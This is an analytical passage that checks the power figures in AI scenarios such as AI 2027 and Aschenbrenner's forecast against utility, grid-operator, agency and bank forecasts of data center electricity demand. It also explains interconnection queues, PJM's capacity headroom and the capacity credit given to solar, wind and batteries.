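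Epoch AI's estimate could be too high if its overhead factor is too large or if companies hadn't yet installed many of the chips. The chips alone would draw about 12 GW, consistent with the figure of over 10 GW in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.5 for overhead. That factor fits a GB200 site with a PUE of about 1.4. Large cloud companies, which own many of the chips, have a PUE nearer 1.2, which would make the factor about 2.1. Using 2.1 for the whole world lowers the total to 25 GW. Lowering it to 15 GW would take a factor of 1.25, which is less than the servers alone require.

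Chips that companies have bought but not yet installed make a bigger difference. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. One quarter is the better guess, because CoreWeave reported installation times of about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. However, Nvidia sometimes books a sale before the cloud company receives the chips.

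| Assumption about the end of 2025 | World AI power |
|---|---|
| All chips sold, overhead of 2.5 (Epoch AI) | 30 GW |
| All chips sold, overhead of 2.1 | 25 GW |
| 16 million H100e installed, overhead of 2.5 | 24 GW |
| 16 million H100e installed, overhead of 2.1 | 20 GW |
| 12 million H100e installed, overhead of 2.5 | 18 GW |
| 12 million H100e installed, overhead of 2.1 | 15 GW |

Dean's 15 GW is therefore right only if installation took six months and every site was as efficient as a large cloud company's. Even then it would be right by accident, because he counted 18 million H100e as available, not 12 million.

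Differences in the definition of an H100e have almost no effect on the comparison. Dean used Total Processing Performance, a measure from American export rules that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Epoch AI compares speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Most AI chips do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so they get the same H100e value under either measure. Dean counted Nvidia's B200 as 2.5 H100e, and Epoch AI counts the closely related GB200 chip as 2.53.

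The remaining problem is that Dean's figures for power per chip are too low. Dean assumes 1,000 W for an H100, which needs at least 1,744 W, and 1,700 W for a B200, although a GB200 chip needs 2,500 to 2,900 W. These two chips and their variants made up much of the world's stock, so errors of 50% to 75% on each make the total too low as well.

The evidence for the end of 2026 is rougher. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have 20.4 GW of facility power. If they have 46% of the world's AI computing and the other sites are equally efficient, the world total is about 44 GW. Because the 46% is uncertain, the total could be between 26 and 68 GW. Dean's 29 GW is near the bottom of that range, and the 38 GW on the *AI 2027* website is closer to the middle. Dean's chip count may also turn out too low this time. Epoch AI expected the world's AI computing to grow two- to threefold in 2026, to between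 40 and 60 million H100e, and Dean's count is 40 million.

Aschenbrenner's world table is harder to check because it counts only the chips shipped in each year. He expected shipments of tens of millions of H100e in 2026, and a total of 20 million growing two to three times would add 20 to 40 million. However, he underestimated AI investment, forecasting $500 billion for 2026, while Epoch AI expected it to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion.

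A scenario can be right about compute and wrong about power, so an auditor should score the two separately. Comparing only Dean's 15 GW with Epoch AI's 30 GW would suggest that the buildout had gone twice as fast as he forecast, although the number of chips was only about 10% higher. Comparing only power would also make Aschenbrenner's forecast for a 2028 cluster look wrong by a factor of four or more, although the largest planned site has about half the computing he expected. Before comparing either scenario with the power supply, it makes sense to keep its H100e figure and replace its power figure.

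## Reconciling scenario figures with utility and agency forecasts

An auditor with a corrected power figure can compare it with forecasts from utilities, grid operators, agencies and banks. These forecasts differ from each other as much as they differ from the scenarios. In Texas, planners' preliminary total for 2032 includes more than 235 GW for data centers, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Can Texas' power grid handle the meteoric rise of AI data centers?* (2026). A projection for 2030 from the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026) implies about 155 GW for all the data centers in the world. Some of that difference comes from what each forecaster counts, but most comes from how they treat projects that may never be built.

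### How forecasters arrive at a number

Utilities start their forecasts with customer requests. A developer who wants to build a campus asks the local utility for a connection of a certain size by a certain date. The utility adds up the requests, discounts the ones it doubts, and sends the result to its grid operator.

PJM has no queue for large customers, so it depends on utilities to submit large load requests for its forecast (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests*, 2026). In September 2026, 12 utilities presented theirs for the forecast due in January 2027. For projects in the next few years, PJM looks for firm commitments, such as a contract for electric service or construction. It treats later projects as "non-firm" and less certain. Utilities also had to ask their large customers whether they had filed the same request elsewhere.

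Existing data centers create another risk of double counting, because their consumption is already in the historical data that PJM uses to project ordinary commercial demand. PJM (2026) therefore subtracts that consumption from the history and forecasts data centers separately.

Agencies and research laboratories mostly estimate demand from equipment. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates how many servers are in use from manufacturers' shipments, multiplies by the power each one draws and how busy it is, and adds the power used for cooling. The calculation doesn't use developers' requests, so speculative projects can't inflate it. But the data arrive late, and a boom shows up only after the equipment has shipped.

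PJM has hired the consultants Charles River Associates to combine the two approaches. Stover and Patria (2026) described the method in August:

1. Estimate national demand from the adoption of AI, the training of new models and ordinary computing, ignoring all limits.
2. Estimate how much the supply of power, chips and materials would allow, and cap demand at the lowest of the three.
3. Give PJM its historical share, 35% of North American data center capacity.
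4. Score every known project in the region on its site and its developer's readiness, and remove duplicates.
5. Fit the projects to the total. If there are too many, assume that some will start late, move, generate their own power or never open. If there are too few, add generic ones.

In the first step, Stover and Patria assume that demand for training will grow 10% a year until 2032 and then shrink 2% a year, because developers will run out of public text and turn to smaller models. This conflicts with scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which the leading company gets around that shortage by generating its own training data. Also, when a limit holds demand down in one year, later years start from the lower level, but nothing in the model can push the forecast above its original path.

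### What each forecast counts

Most global forecasts give annual energy use. The IEA projects that data centers of all kinds will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, up from 485 TWh in 2025. In November 2025, Gartner, a market research firm, forecast a similar rise over the same years, from 448 to 980 TWh. It expects AI servers alone, without cooling, to go from 93 to 432 TWh. For the United States, Lawrence Berkeley's December 2024 report projected 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, up from 176 TWh in 2023.

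Banks and think tanks more often forecast power. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) puts the average draw of American data centers at 31 GW in 2025, 41 GW in 2026 and 66 GW in 2027. The bank expects capacity of about 95 GW at the end of 2027 and assumes that sites will use 70% of it. It works from a schedule of individual sites based on permits, announcements and satellite images. About 72% of the data centers due to open within a year did so on time, so Goldman Sachs counts about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year, and about 50% over two years.

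EPRI estimated 5 GW of peak facility power for AI alone in the United States in August 2025 and more than 50 GW by 2030. *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (Pilz, Mahmood and Heim, RAND, 2025) extrapolates the growth in chip supply and projects 68 GW worldwide in 2027 and 327 GW in 2030.

Grid planners forecast the highest hourly demand from all customers combined. Utility Dive reports that NERC, the reliability organization, expects summer peak demand on the North American grid to grow by 224 GW (24%) in ten years, with data centers accounting for most of the rise. It expects winter peak demand to grow by 246 GW.

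| Forecast | Region | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | World | Energy, all data centers | 950 TWh in 2030 |
| Gartner | World | Energy, all data centers | 980 TWh in 2030 |
| RAND | World | Rated power, AI only | 68 GW in 2027, 327 GW in 2030 |
| Lawrence Berkeley | US | Energy, all data centers | 325–580 TWh in 2028 |
| Goldman Sachs | US | Average power, all data centers | 66 GW in 2027 |
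| EPRI | US | Rated power, AI only | Over 50 GW by 2030 |
| EIA | US | Generation for all customers, power sector only | 4,423 TWh in 2027 |
| NERC | North America | Summer peak, all customers | 224 GW of growth by 2035 |
| PJM | Mid-Atlantic and Midwest | Summer peak, all customers | 222 GW in 2036 |
| ERCOT, preliminary | Most of Texas | Peak, all customers | 368 GW in 2032 |

### Putting two figures on the same footing

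An auditor can make a scenario comparable with any of these in six steps. The examples use the end of 2027 because *AI 2027* has a figure for that date.

1. **Region.** Scale a world total to the United States, for example by the 72% share in customs records. Forecasts for PJM or Texas cover a much smaller area and need scaling up, which is less reliable.
2. **AI or all data centers.** Subtract ordinary data centers. Goldman Sachs' figures imply 45 GW of American capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's chip counts, at 72%, put 11 to 22 GW of that in AI, depending on how many chips companies had installed. That leaves 23 to 34 GW for everything else. Growth of 4% a year, which Stover and Patria use for ordinary computing, would bring the midpoint to about 31 GW by the end of 2027.
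3. **Energy or power.** Convert annual terawatt-hours to average gigawatts.
4. **Average or rated power.** Convert average draw to rated power with the forecaster's own load factor. Goldman Sachs uses 70% and Lawrence Berkeley used 50%, so the same energy implies 40% more capacity on the laboratory's assumption.
5. **Date.** Treat an annual total as a mid-year figure. Dean's world total grows from 29 GW to 62 GW during 2027, so its mid-year value is only about 42 GW.
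6. **Requests counted twice.** Discount any forecast that includes customers' requests. Forecasts based on shipments or chip production don't need this step.

The IEA's 950 TWh for 2030 covers all data centers, so the AI share has to be estimated. The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030, while total data center use grows by 465 TWh. If use by other data centers doesn't fall, AI-focused ones used at most 233 TWh in 2025. If use by the others grows 4% a year, the figure is about 202 TWh. Tripling these two figures gives an average power of 69 to 80 GW in 2030. Gartner's forecast of 432 TWh for AI servers comes close to this range, at about 64 GW after adding network equipment and cooling.

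### The 50 gigawatts of AI 2027

The table converts each forecast to Dean's measure, the rated facility power of American AI data centers:

| Source | Conversion | US AI, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's figure | None | 50 GW |
| Dean's chips with corrected watts | 78 GW worldwide × 70–83% | 55–65 GW |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | 66 GW ÷ 70%, minus 31 GW | 64 GW |
| IEA, 2026 | 350–403 TWh a year ÷ 8.76 ÷ 70% × 72% | 41–47 GW |
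| RAND, 2025 | 68 GW × 72% | 49 GW |
| Lawrence Berkeley, 2024 | 306–515 TWh a year ÷ 8.76 ÷ 50%, minus 31 GW | 39–87 GW |
| Epoch AI, earlier forecast | None | 20–30 GW |
| EPRI, 2025 | Steady growth from 5 GW to 50 GW | 15–18 GW |

Dean's figure falls between the two forecasts from 2026, so those forecasts are no reason to call it extreme. The fairer comparison multiplies his chip count by a realistic wattage per chip. That gives 55 to 65 GW, which agrees with the Goldman Sachs forecast but exceeds the IEA figure by 8 to 24 GW.

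The two forecasters also disagree about growth, so definitions can't explain the rest of the gap. Goldman Sachs' American figure was about half of the IEA's world total at the end of 2025. It would be 85% by the end of 2027, which is compatible with the IEA's total only if other countries nearly stop building. Goldman's forecast requires developers to add 36.3 GW in 2027, more than four times what they added in 2025. If half of that is delayed until 2028, American AI capacity at the end of 2027 falls to about 46 GW, within the IEA range.

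The two lowest figures are out of date. Epoch AI's database implies about 44 GW of AI capacity worldwide in late 2026, so the United States probably had around 32 GW a year before the date that Epoch AI's earlier forecast was for. EPRI's starting point of 5 GW, estimated in August 2025, was also too low, because the chips companies had installed by December implied 11 to 22 GW.

RAND's 49 GW is weaker support for Dean than it looks, because both extrapolated the growth in chip production and any mistake about chips would affect both. Lawrence Berkeley's range is too wide to settle much, and its width depends partly on the load factor. With a load factor of 70% instead of 50%, the same energy would leave 19 to 53 GW for AI.

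### Aschenbrenner's world totals

The table compares Aschenbrenner's world totals with the IEA's, all as average power. The last two columns use the IEA's growth rates for the years between 2025 and 2030:

| Year | Aschenbrenner, all AI | IEA, AI-focused data centers | IEA, all data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 24 GW | 29–33 GW | 63 GW |
| 2028 | 97 GW | 45–51 GW | 83 GW |
| 2030 | 485 GW | 69–80 GW | 108 GW |

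For 2026, the scenario's estimate of AI electricity use is below the IEA's, mainly because the scenario counts only the chips shipped that year. By 2028 the scenario has AI using more electricity than the IEA expects for all the world's data centers combined, and by 2030 more than four times the IEA's figure.

Two corrections reduce the gap. Counting the whole fleet with more efficient chips lowers his 2030 figure to about 410 GW, and using a load factor of 70% instead of nearly 100% then lowers it to 287 GW, which is still about four times the IEA's figure for AI. The US part of his total, 240 to 350 GW, is five to seven times EPRI's 50 GW.

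The rest of the gap is a real disagreement about the late 2020s. Forecasts that extend the growth in chips put rated power in 2030 at 327 GW (RAND), about 300 GW (the AI Futures Project's revised estimate) and 410 GW (Aschenbrenner's chips), while the IEA's AI figure is 99 to 114 GW on the same basis. The IEA argues that tighter supplies of grid connections, power equipment and chips, including a shortage of high-bandwidth memory until at least the end of 2027, make faster growth less likely. The need for outside investors is another limit, since the largest companies can no longer pay for construction from their own balance sheets. The IEA sees a chance of higher demand after 2030, once suppliers have expanded.

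Aschenbrenner's table also assumes that companies invest $8 trillion a year by 2030. Anyone who accepts that figure should expect roughly the power demand he projects. The IEA's forecast assumes far less investment.

### Requests that never become demand

Utility forecasts tend to overstate demand because asking for power is much easier than building a data center. Goldman Sachs notes that developers often apply in several regions at once and go ahead only at the best site. If three utilities each include the same campus, a national total that adds up their forecasts may count it three times. The industry calls such projects phantom load. One commentary in RTO Insider suggests that most of the projects now asking for a connection may never receive power. Projects that do get built can also inflate a forecast, because data centers often start with a larger grid connection than they need and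 add servers over several years.

Texas is the extreme case. According to Utility Dive, a 2025 state law, SB 6, made ERCOT include the large customers reported by utilities in its forecasts. In April 2026, ERCOT (2026) published a preliminary forecast with a peak of 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, when the record was 85.5 GW. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, suggested that the numbers were probably too high. Consistent with that, ERCOT's recap for the month lists 321 GW of applications with no studies submitted, 93.7 GW under review, and only 5.9 GW connected and energized.

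The unadjusted forecast for 2026 has already proved too high. Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026) reports that it allowed for a peak of up to 112 GW, which ERCOT then adjusted to between 90 and 98 GW. The record set on July 22 was 91.1 GW, which is 5.6 GW above the old record and about a fifth of the 26.5 GW increase in the unadjusted forecast. If the same fraction of the forecast increase occurred by 2032, demand would rise by about 60 GW instead of 282 GW. This calculation is crude because it uses only one summer, and hot weather affects any peak, but the result matches an earlier ERCOT estimate. RTO Insider's *ERCOT* (2025) reported 60 GW of additional demand by 2031, after ERCOT had discounted the utilities' figures using historical data.

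ERCOT offered regulators two ways to adjust the new forecast. One used the share of computing projects due by March 2026 that had started drawing power. The other counted only the projects in "Batch Zero", the first group that ERCOT will study together. On June 18, the state's utility commission chose Batch Zero, and ERCOT expected an adjusted number by mid-August. But ERCOT told its market participants that on August 3 Governor Greg Abbott had ordered it to verify data center projects before advancing them. A week after the order, ERCOT asked the commission to excuse it from the deadline for classifying the projects. Cobler (2026), in *ERCOT*, reported that officials in late July were talking of demand doubling by 2032. That would mean roughly 180 GW, half the April figure.

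PJM's forecast is much less inflated. It projects up to about 30 GW of data center growth between 2025 and 2030, which implies about 86 GW nationwide if the region keeps 35% of the market. Goldman Sachs expects 50 GW of that growth by the end of 2027. Even so, PJM executives have warned that the forecasts they receive from utilities have grown to irrational levels, according to Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*.

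Electricity customers pay for these errors because PJM uses its forecast to decide how much generating capacity to buy. In November 2026, consumer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor asked PJM to delay its December capacity auction, saying that holding it with data centers still in the forecast could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

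### How forecasts have changed

Forecasters who rely on past consumption or slow annual surveys tend to make the opposite error, treating the start of a boom as noise and then catching up over several editions. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* shows that its ten-year growth forecast rose from 55 GW in the 2022 edition to 80 GW in 2023, 132 GW in 2024 and 224 GW in 2025. *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand* (Behr, 2026) reports that PJM forecast annual growth in peak demand of 0.3% in 2021 and 3.6% in January 2026.

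NERC's number was already half a year old when NERC released it in January 2026, because the industry compiled the underlying projections in mid-2025, according to Power Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources* (2026). It can also be too high, because it is built from the same kind of regional forecasts that count speculative projects. Grid Strategies' *A preliminary review of seasonal capacity supply*, a critique of NERC's assessment, recommends updating the assessment's demand forecasts with realistic analyses of data center growth.

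The lag may be clearest in the EIA's short-term forecast, which shows power-sector generation rising by about 160 TWh between 2025 and 2027. Goldman Sachs' figures, averaged over each year, show data centers alone using about 220 TWh more over the same period. Both could be right only if data centers made a lot of their own power, which the EIA's total leaves out, or if other customers used less. More likely, the EIA's forecast is too low or Goldman Sachs' is too high.

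The most recent revisions have moved near-term forecasts down and long-term ones up:

| Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NERC, ten-year growth in summer peak | 132 GW (2024) | 224 GW (2025) |
| PJM, annual growth over ten years | 3.1% (2025) | 3.6% (January 2026) |
| PJM, summer peak in 2028 | – | 4.4 GW lower (January 2026) |
| IEA, world data centers in 2030 | – | Almost unchanged (2026) |
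| PJM, emergency purchase of capacity | 6.8 GW | As little as 0.63 GW (November 2026) |

PJM lowered its forecast for every year through 2032 but expects the peak to reach about 222 GW by 2036, according to PA Environment Daily (2026). A year earlier, it expected the peak to take 15 years to reach 220 GW. Power Magazine's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory* (2026) puts the cut for summer 2026 at 2.6 GW, or 1.6%. Large customers accounted for 0.7 percentage points of the 1.6% cut and a weaker economy for 0.5 points, according to the American Public Power Association (2026).

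The cut in PJM's emergency purchase is sharper. PJM had planned to buy 6.8 GW of extra capacity to cover growth from data centers. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that, after utilities lowered their forecasts again, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need only 0.63 GW. A shortfall is the difference between two large numbers, so a modest change in the forecast can remove most of it.

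PJM has also begun to check its data center forecasts against the peak loads that utilities report. Its January 2025 forecast for that July was 7.7 GW, and utilities reported 8.2 GW, about 6% more (PJM, 2026). In Dominion, the Virginia utility zone with the most data centers, the data center load was 5.6 GW against a forecast of 5.0 GW.

That test was made only six months ahead, and it has other weaknesses. The utilities supplied both the requests behind the forecast and the readings used to check it, and the forecast may include some customers other than data centers, according to Boyd's *Data Center Accuracy Report* (2026). A quarter of the load that PJM forecasts for 2030 is in zones for which it shows no past readings. The result does suggest that PJM's forecasts are sound for projects that are nearly finished, but its forecasts for projects that developers have yet to start are doubtful.

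### The sceptics' case

Similar predictions were made about the internet. In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that it already used about 8% of US electricity, and that half of the grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley found the estimate for the internet about eight times too high, largely because Huber and Mills had assumed far too much power for each computer and its supporting equipment. In 2023, data centers used 4.4% of US electricity.

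Sceptics gained more evidence over the next two decades. Masanet, Shehabi, Koomey and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates*, found that the amount of computing in the world's data centers rose by about 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%. Servers had become more efficient, and companies had moved work from badly run server rooms to large, well-run sites. Koomey and Masanet have since argued that multiplying today's energy use by expected growth in computing greatly overestimates future use. Amory Lovins, a co-founder of the energy institute RMI, has applied the argument to AI, warning that utilities may build power plants for data centers that never open and leave their customers to pay.

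Data center electricity demand grew much faster in 2025 than in the 2010s. The IEA reports that the world's data centers used 17% more electricity than in 2024, almost three times the total growth over eight years of the 2010s. Use by AI-focused sites rose 50%. The sceptics are right that efficiency is improving quickly, and the IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. But people have moved to video, reasoning models and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer.

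American figures show the same break. Goldman Sachs' estimates imply that data centers used about 250 TWh in 2025, over 40% more than in 2023. The baseline is also more reliable than it was in 1999, because utilities in PJM now report how much power data centers draw, whereas Huber and Mills had to guess the power of each computer.

*ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that in the six weeks after late July 2026, weekly average peak loads in Texas all exceeded a record set in 2023. But the highest peak was only 6.5% above the old record after three years, and population and the wider economy were growing too. Records like these support a forecast of steady growth, but not one in which demand quadruples by 2032.

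The sceptics have been right about the utilities' requests but, so far, wrong about consumption. Their argument is weakest for 2027, because much of the capacity due by then is already under construction, and much stronger for the 2030s, where forecasts depend on unsigned contracts. If the money runs out or efficiency starts to outpace use, the gigawatts forecast for the 2030s will disappear first.

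## Connecting to the grid: queues for new customers and new power plants

Whether a cluster can get power from the grid by a certain date depends on two separate waiting lists, one for power plants seeking permission to supply electricity and one for large customers seeking permission to draw it. The 2,000 GW figure in headlines counts power plants, and solar farms and batteries make up about three quarters of it. Readers can mistake it for demand from data centers because news stories call both lists "the interconnection queue".

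| | Power plants | Large customers |
|---|---|---|
| Who is waiting | Solar, wind, gas and battery developers | Data centers, factories |
| Size | 2,061 GW nationwide, end of 2025 | About 415 GW in Texas alone, April 2026 |
| Who handles requests | Grid operators, mostly under FERC rules | Mostly local utilities, under state rules |
| Records of past projects | National surveys covering 25 years | Scattered, with no common format |

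### How a power plant joins the grid

Every major American grid uses roughly the same steps for a new plant, which Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) sets out:

1. The developer files a request, usually with a deposit and proof that it has land.
2. The grid operator models the network at peak demand and estimates the cost of the upgrades that the plant would require (the system impact study). The developer then decides whether to continue. Almost 40% of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this stage.
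3. The operator works out how to connect the plant physically and gives the developer a second cost estimate (the facilities study).
4. The developer and the utility sign an interconnection agreement.
5. The utility builds the upgrades, the developer builds the plant, and the operator allows it to start.

Withdrawals delay the projects that remain. Grid operators study each project on the assumption that those ahead of it in the queue will pay for their upgrades, so when one drops out, the operator may have to redo the studies of those behind it. In an extreme case, a new study raised a 242 MW wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was running. Most operators now study projects in groups and divide the cost of shared upgrades among them, so a single withdrawal causes less disruption.

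The first group of projects under PJM's new rules shrank from 306 in the first phase to 216 in the second and 130 in the third, according to PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). The impact studies for these phases took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days, or about 15 months in total, not counting any time between phases.

The whole process takes much longer than the studies. The median plant waited less than 20 months for its connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Berkeley Lab's July 2026 survey, as summarized by the American Public Power Association, put the median time from request to signed agreement at well over three years in 2025, and from request to operation at more than five. Waits show some signs of shortening. Plants that opened in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 for those that opened in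 2025, according to *Queues Are Healing* (2026) by Interconnection.fyi, a company that sells queue data. These medians leave out many plants, since Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up 2025 Edition* (2025) had start dates for only 72% of the operating projects.

Texas connects new power plants faster than other US grids. Under its "connect and manage" approach, ERCOT lets a plant connect before the utility has finished the upgrades, as long as the plant accepts cuts in its output when lines are full. pv magazine's *ERCOT outperformed on interconnection in 2024 likely due to connect and manage* (2026) credits this approach with much of the state's lead. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee published a summary of a bill to extend the approach to other grids, which says that Texas connects projects about two years faster than the rest of the country. However, the summary promotes the bill,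 and other differences between Texas and the rest of the country may explain some of the gap.

Other grids offer a similar service, but developers choose the slower, guaranteed kind for 87% of requested capacity because only plants with guaranteed service can earn payments for being available when demand is high. A plant connected on the faster terms provides cheap energy for most of the year, but planners can't count on it in a shortage. It therefore contributes much more to a scenario's annual terawatt-hours than to its peak gigawatts.

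### Why a long queue is not a supply forecast

Most of the power plants in the queue will probably never be built. Berkeley Lab found that of the capacity that requested a connection between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was operating by the end of 2025, 75% had withdrawn, and 12% was still pending. At that 13% rate, the 2,061 GW in the queue today would yield about 270 GW, spread over many years.

A signed agreement is better evidence, but more than 40% of projects withdraw even after signing. PJM has a large backlog of plants that have finished their studies but aren't under construction. *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), reports that about 57 GW there has cleared its studies and has either signed agreements or been offered them. Separately from that 57 GW, about 24 GW of PJM projects with signed agreements have ended since 2020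 without ever operating, including 13.5 GW of gas plants, mainly because of permit refusals, late equipment and financing that fell through. The main obstacle in PJM was once the queue, but now it is getting approved plants built.

For a rough national estimate, an auditor can start with the 536 GW that had a draft or signed agreement at the end of 2025:

| Type | In the queue | With a draft or signed agreement | Left if 40% withdraw |
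|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 253 GW | 46 GW | 27 GW |
| Solar | 773 GW | 247 GW | 148 GW |
| Storage | 749 GW | 165 GW | 99 GW |
| Wind | 220 GW | 73 GW | 44 GW |

The last column is too high for solar, storage and wind, since the true withdrawal rate is above 40%, and probably too low for gas, since Interconnection.fyi finds that gas plants are built at much higher rates than the rest. Even if every gas plant with an agreement opened, the country would gain 46 GW of gas, less than a fifth of the gas capacity in the queue.

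The total also changes for reasons unrelated to construction. In May 2026, 353 projects with 43.1 GW dropped out of PJM's queue because PJM had made everyone in its old queue reapply, and these projects hadn't moved to the new one. The total also depends on who is counting. For June 2026, S&P Global (2026) counted 1,740 GW, while Interconnection.fyi counted 1,919 GW, a difference of 179 GW, which is more than PJM's peak demand.

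Gas capacity in the queue grew 23% in the first half of 2026, to 305 GW, while solar shrank. But some of these gas plants won't add to the general supply. Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More* found that requests in Texas and the Midwest had begun to mention data centers by name. A plant built for one campus will mostly supply that campus, so an auditor who also counts it as supply for other clusters counts it twice.

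### How a large customer gets connected

A data center developer applies to the local utility for a connection, and the utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load and, in some regions, whether there is enough generation. The two then sign a service agreement. The utility builds the substation and any new lines, and the site starts to draw power in stages as its buildings open.

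Utilities increasingly want financial commitments before they build. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe letters of credit, security deposits and contracts that require customers to pay for power even if they don't use it. Utilities often face no penalty if they deliver late. In one typical case, a utility agrees to supply 500 MW in 2027 and later delays to 2029 because it can't get large transformers or other equipment sooner. An auditor should therefore treat a utility's date as the earliest possible one.

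Completion rates for new customers are hard to find because each utility keeps its own list of requests. Texas publishes the most data. In October 2025, data centers had pending requests to connect 143.5 GW to ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. In April 2026, pending requests from large customers of all kinds totaled about 415 GW, compared with 5.9 GW already connected. Most of these requests are too recent to have succeeded or failed, so they don't give a completion rate.

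The local utility may also be small compared with the cluster. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) notes that AES Ohio expects more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak. Its current peak must therefore be a little over 3 GW, so one 10 GW campus would need about three times as much power as all its current customers use at peak.

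### The headroom test

A region can have room on its power lines and still not have enough power plants. Planners check this with a subtraction:

headroom = firm capacity − peak demand − required reserves

PJM buys firm capacity in auctions held well before the year of delivery. For June 2027 to May 2028, it secured 134,478 MW but needed about 141,000 MW to cover peak demand and reserves. The shortfall was 6,517 MW according to Eliahou Ontiveros et al. and 6.6 GW according to FERC (2026).

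The reserve margins give nearly the same answer. PJM's margin was 14.4% against a target of 20%, so it had 114.4/120, or 95.3%, of what it needed. Dividing 134,478 MW by 0.953 gives a requirement of about 141,100 MW, which is 6.6 GW more than PJM bought.

The subtraction only works if all three numbers are on the same basis. The auction figure of 134 GW is accredited capacity, which is discounted for breakdowns and bad weather, while the 20% margin is measured against installed capacity. PJM scales its requirement down by a similar discount before comparing it with the auction figure. Some utilities also arrange their own supply outside the auction, so neither their plants nor their customers appear in it. An auditor who simply subtracts PJM's summer peak of about 160 GW from 134 GW will therefore wrongly conclude that PJM is already 26 GW short.

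A grid with negative headroom still has enough power on nearly every day, but it loses its safety margin, which PJM sizes so that shortages should happen only about once in ten years. The 141 GW already includes data centers that PJM expects to be running by then, so subtracting a scenario's cluster counts it twice if it is one of them.

In the following year's auction, PJM secured 138,318 MW for 2028/29, an increase of 3.8 GW (PJM, 2026). But prices hit the cap and the shortfall grew (Howland, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, 2026), so the requirement must have risen by more than 3.8 GW. FERC approved only part of PJM's planned emergency purchase because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed it (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, 2026). The utilities later cut their forecasts, which suggests that the earlier forecasts caused part of the shortfall.

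Texas has no capacity auction, so it has no comparable official shortfall. Generators there earn money by selling energy, mostly at high prices when supply is tight. ERCOT has forecast that it won't have enough power to meet demand in summer 2028, but that result depends heavily on which demand forecast it uses. NERC's regional assessments, a more cautious guide, find a risk of shortfalls over the next decade in 13 of 23 areas of North America.

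### Why solar, wind and batteries count for less

Planners usually work out a plant's firm capacity from its effective load carrying capability (ELCC), which is roughly the amount of perfectly reliable capacity that would improve reliability as much as the plant does. Firm capacity is a smaller share of rated capacity for solar, wind and batteries than for gas plants, and that share falls as a grid adds more of them.

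Solar plants all produce at about the same hours. The first ones in a region help meet demand on hot afternoons, when it is highest. Once there are many, the grid is most likely to run short around sunset instead, when an extra solar farm produces almost nothing. In some congested parts of Texas, planners now give solar no credit when they work out how much firm capacity they need.

Batteries are limited by how long they can discharge. A 1 GW battery that can run for four hours holds 4 GWh, so it can replace a 1 GW power plant through a four-hour shortage but can supply only 0.5 GW throughout an eight-hour one. As a grid adds four-hour batteries, they cover the short shortages and leave the long ones, so each new battery helps less than the last.

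The credit also depends on the grid's rules. Since 2024, PJM has based it on what one more plant of that type would add. For a type whose value is falling, this gives a lower number than the average for all existing plants. The grid operator for much of the Midwest calculates a separate credit for each season. The same solar farm can therefore receive quite different credits in two states, so an auditor should use the local figure.

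### Yearly additions compared with data center growth

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the United States is adding about 15 GW of firm capacity a year, net of losses, and that this will rise to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade. They expect new data centers to need 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. By their count, spare capacity across the country is close to zero and will turn negative in 2027. SemiAnalysis sells the models behind these numbers, so it is worth setting them beside other estimates:

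| Source | What it measures | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | New firm capacity, US, per year | About 15 |
| SemiAnalysis | New data centers, US, 2026 | 21 |
| Goldman Sachs | New data center capacity, US, 2026 | About 14 |
| Goldman Sachs | New data center capacity, US, 2027 | 36 |
| NERC | Growth in summer peak, all customers, North America, per year | 22 |
| PJM | Increase in capacity bought, 2027/28 to 2028/29 | 3.8 |
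| PJM | Forecast growth in peak, 2024–2030, per year | 5.3 |

The Goldman Sachs figure for 2026 comes from dividing its estimates of average draw by its 70% load factor. By the bank's numbers, new data centers would use nearly all of the firm capacity the country adds in 2026 and more than twice what it adds in 2027. NERC's figure includes Canada and speculative projects. PJM's own numbers have the same gap on a smaller scale and don't depend on SemiAnalysis.

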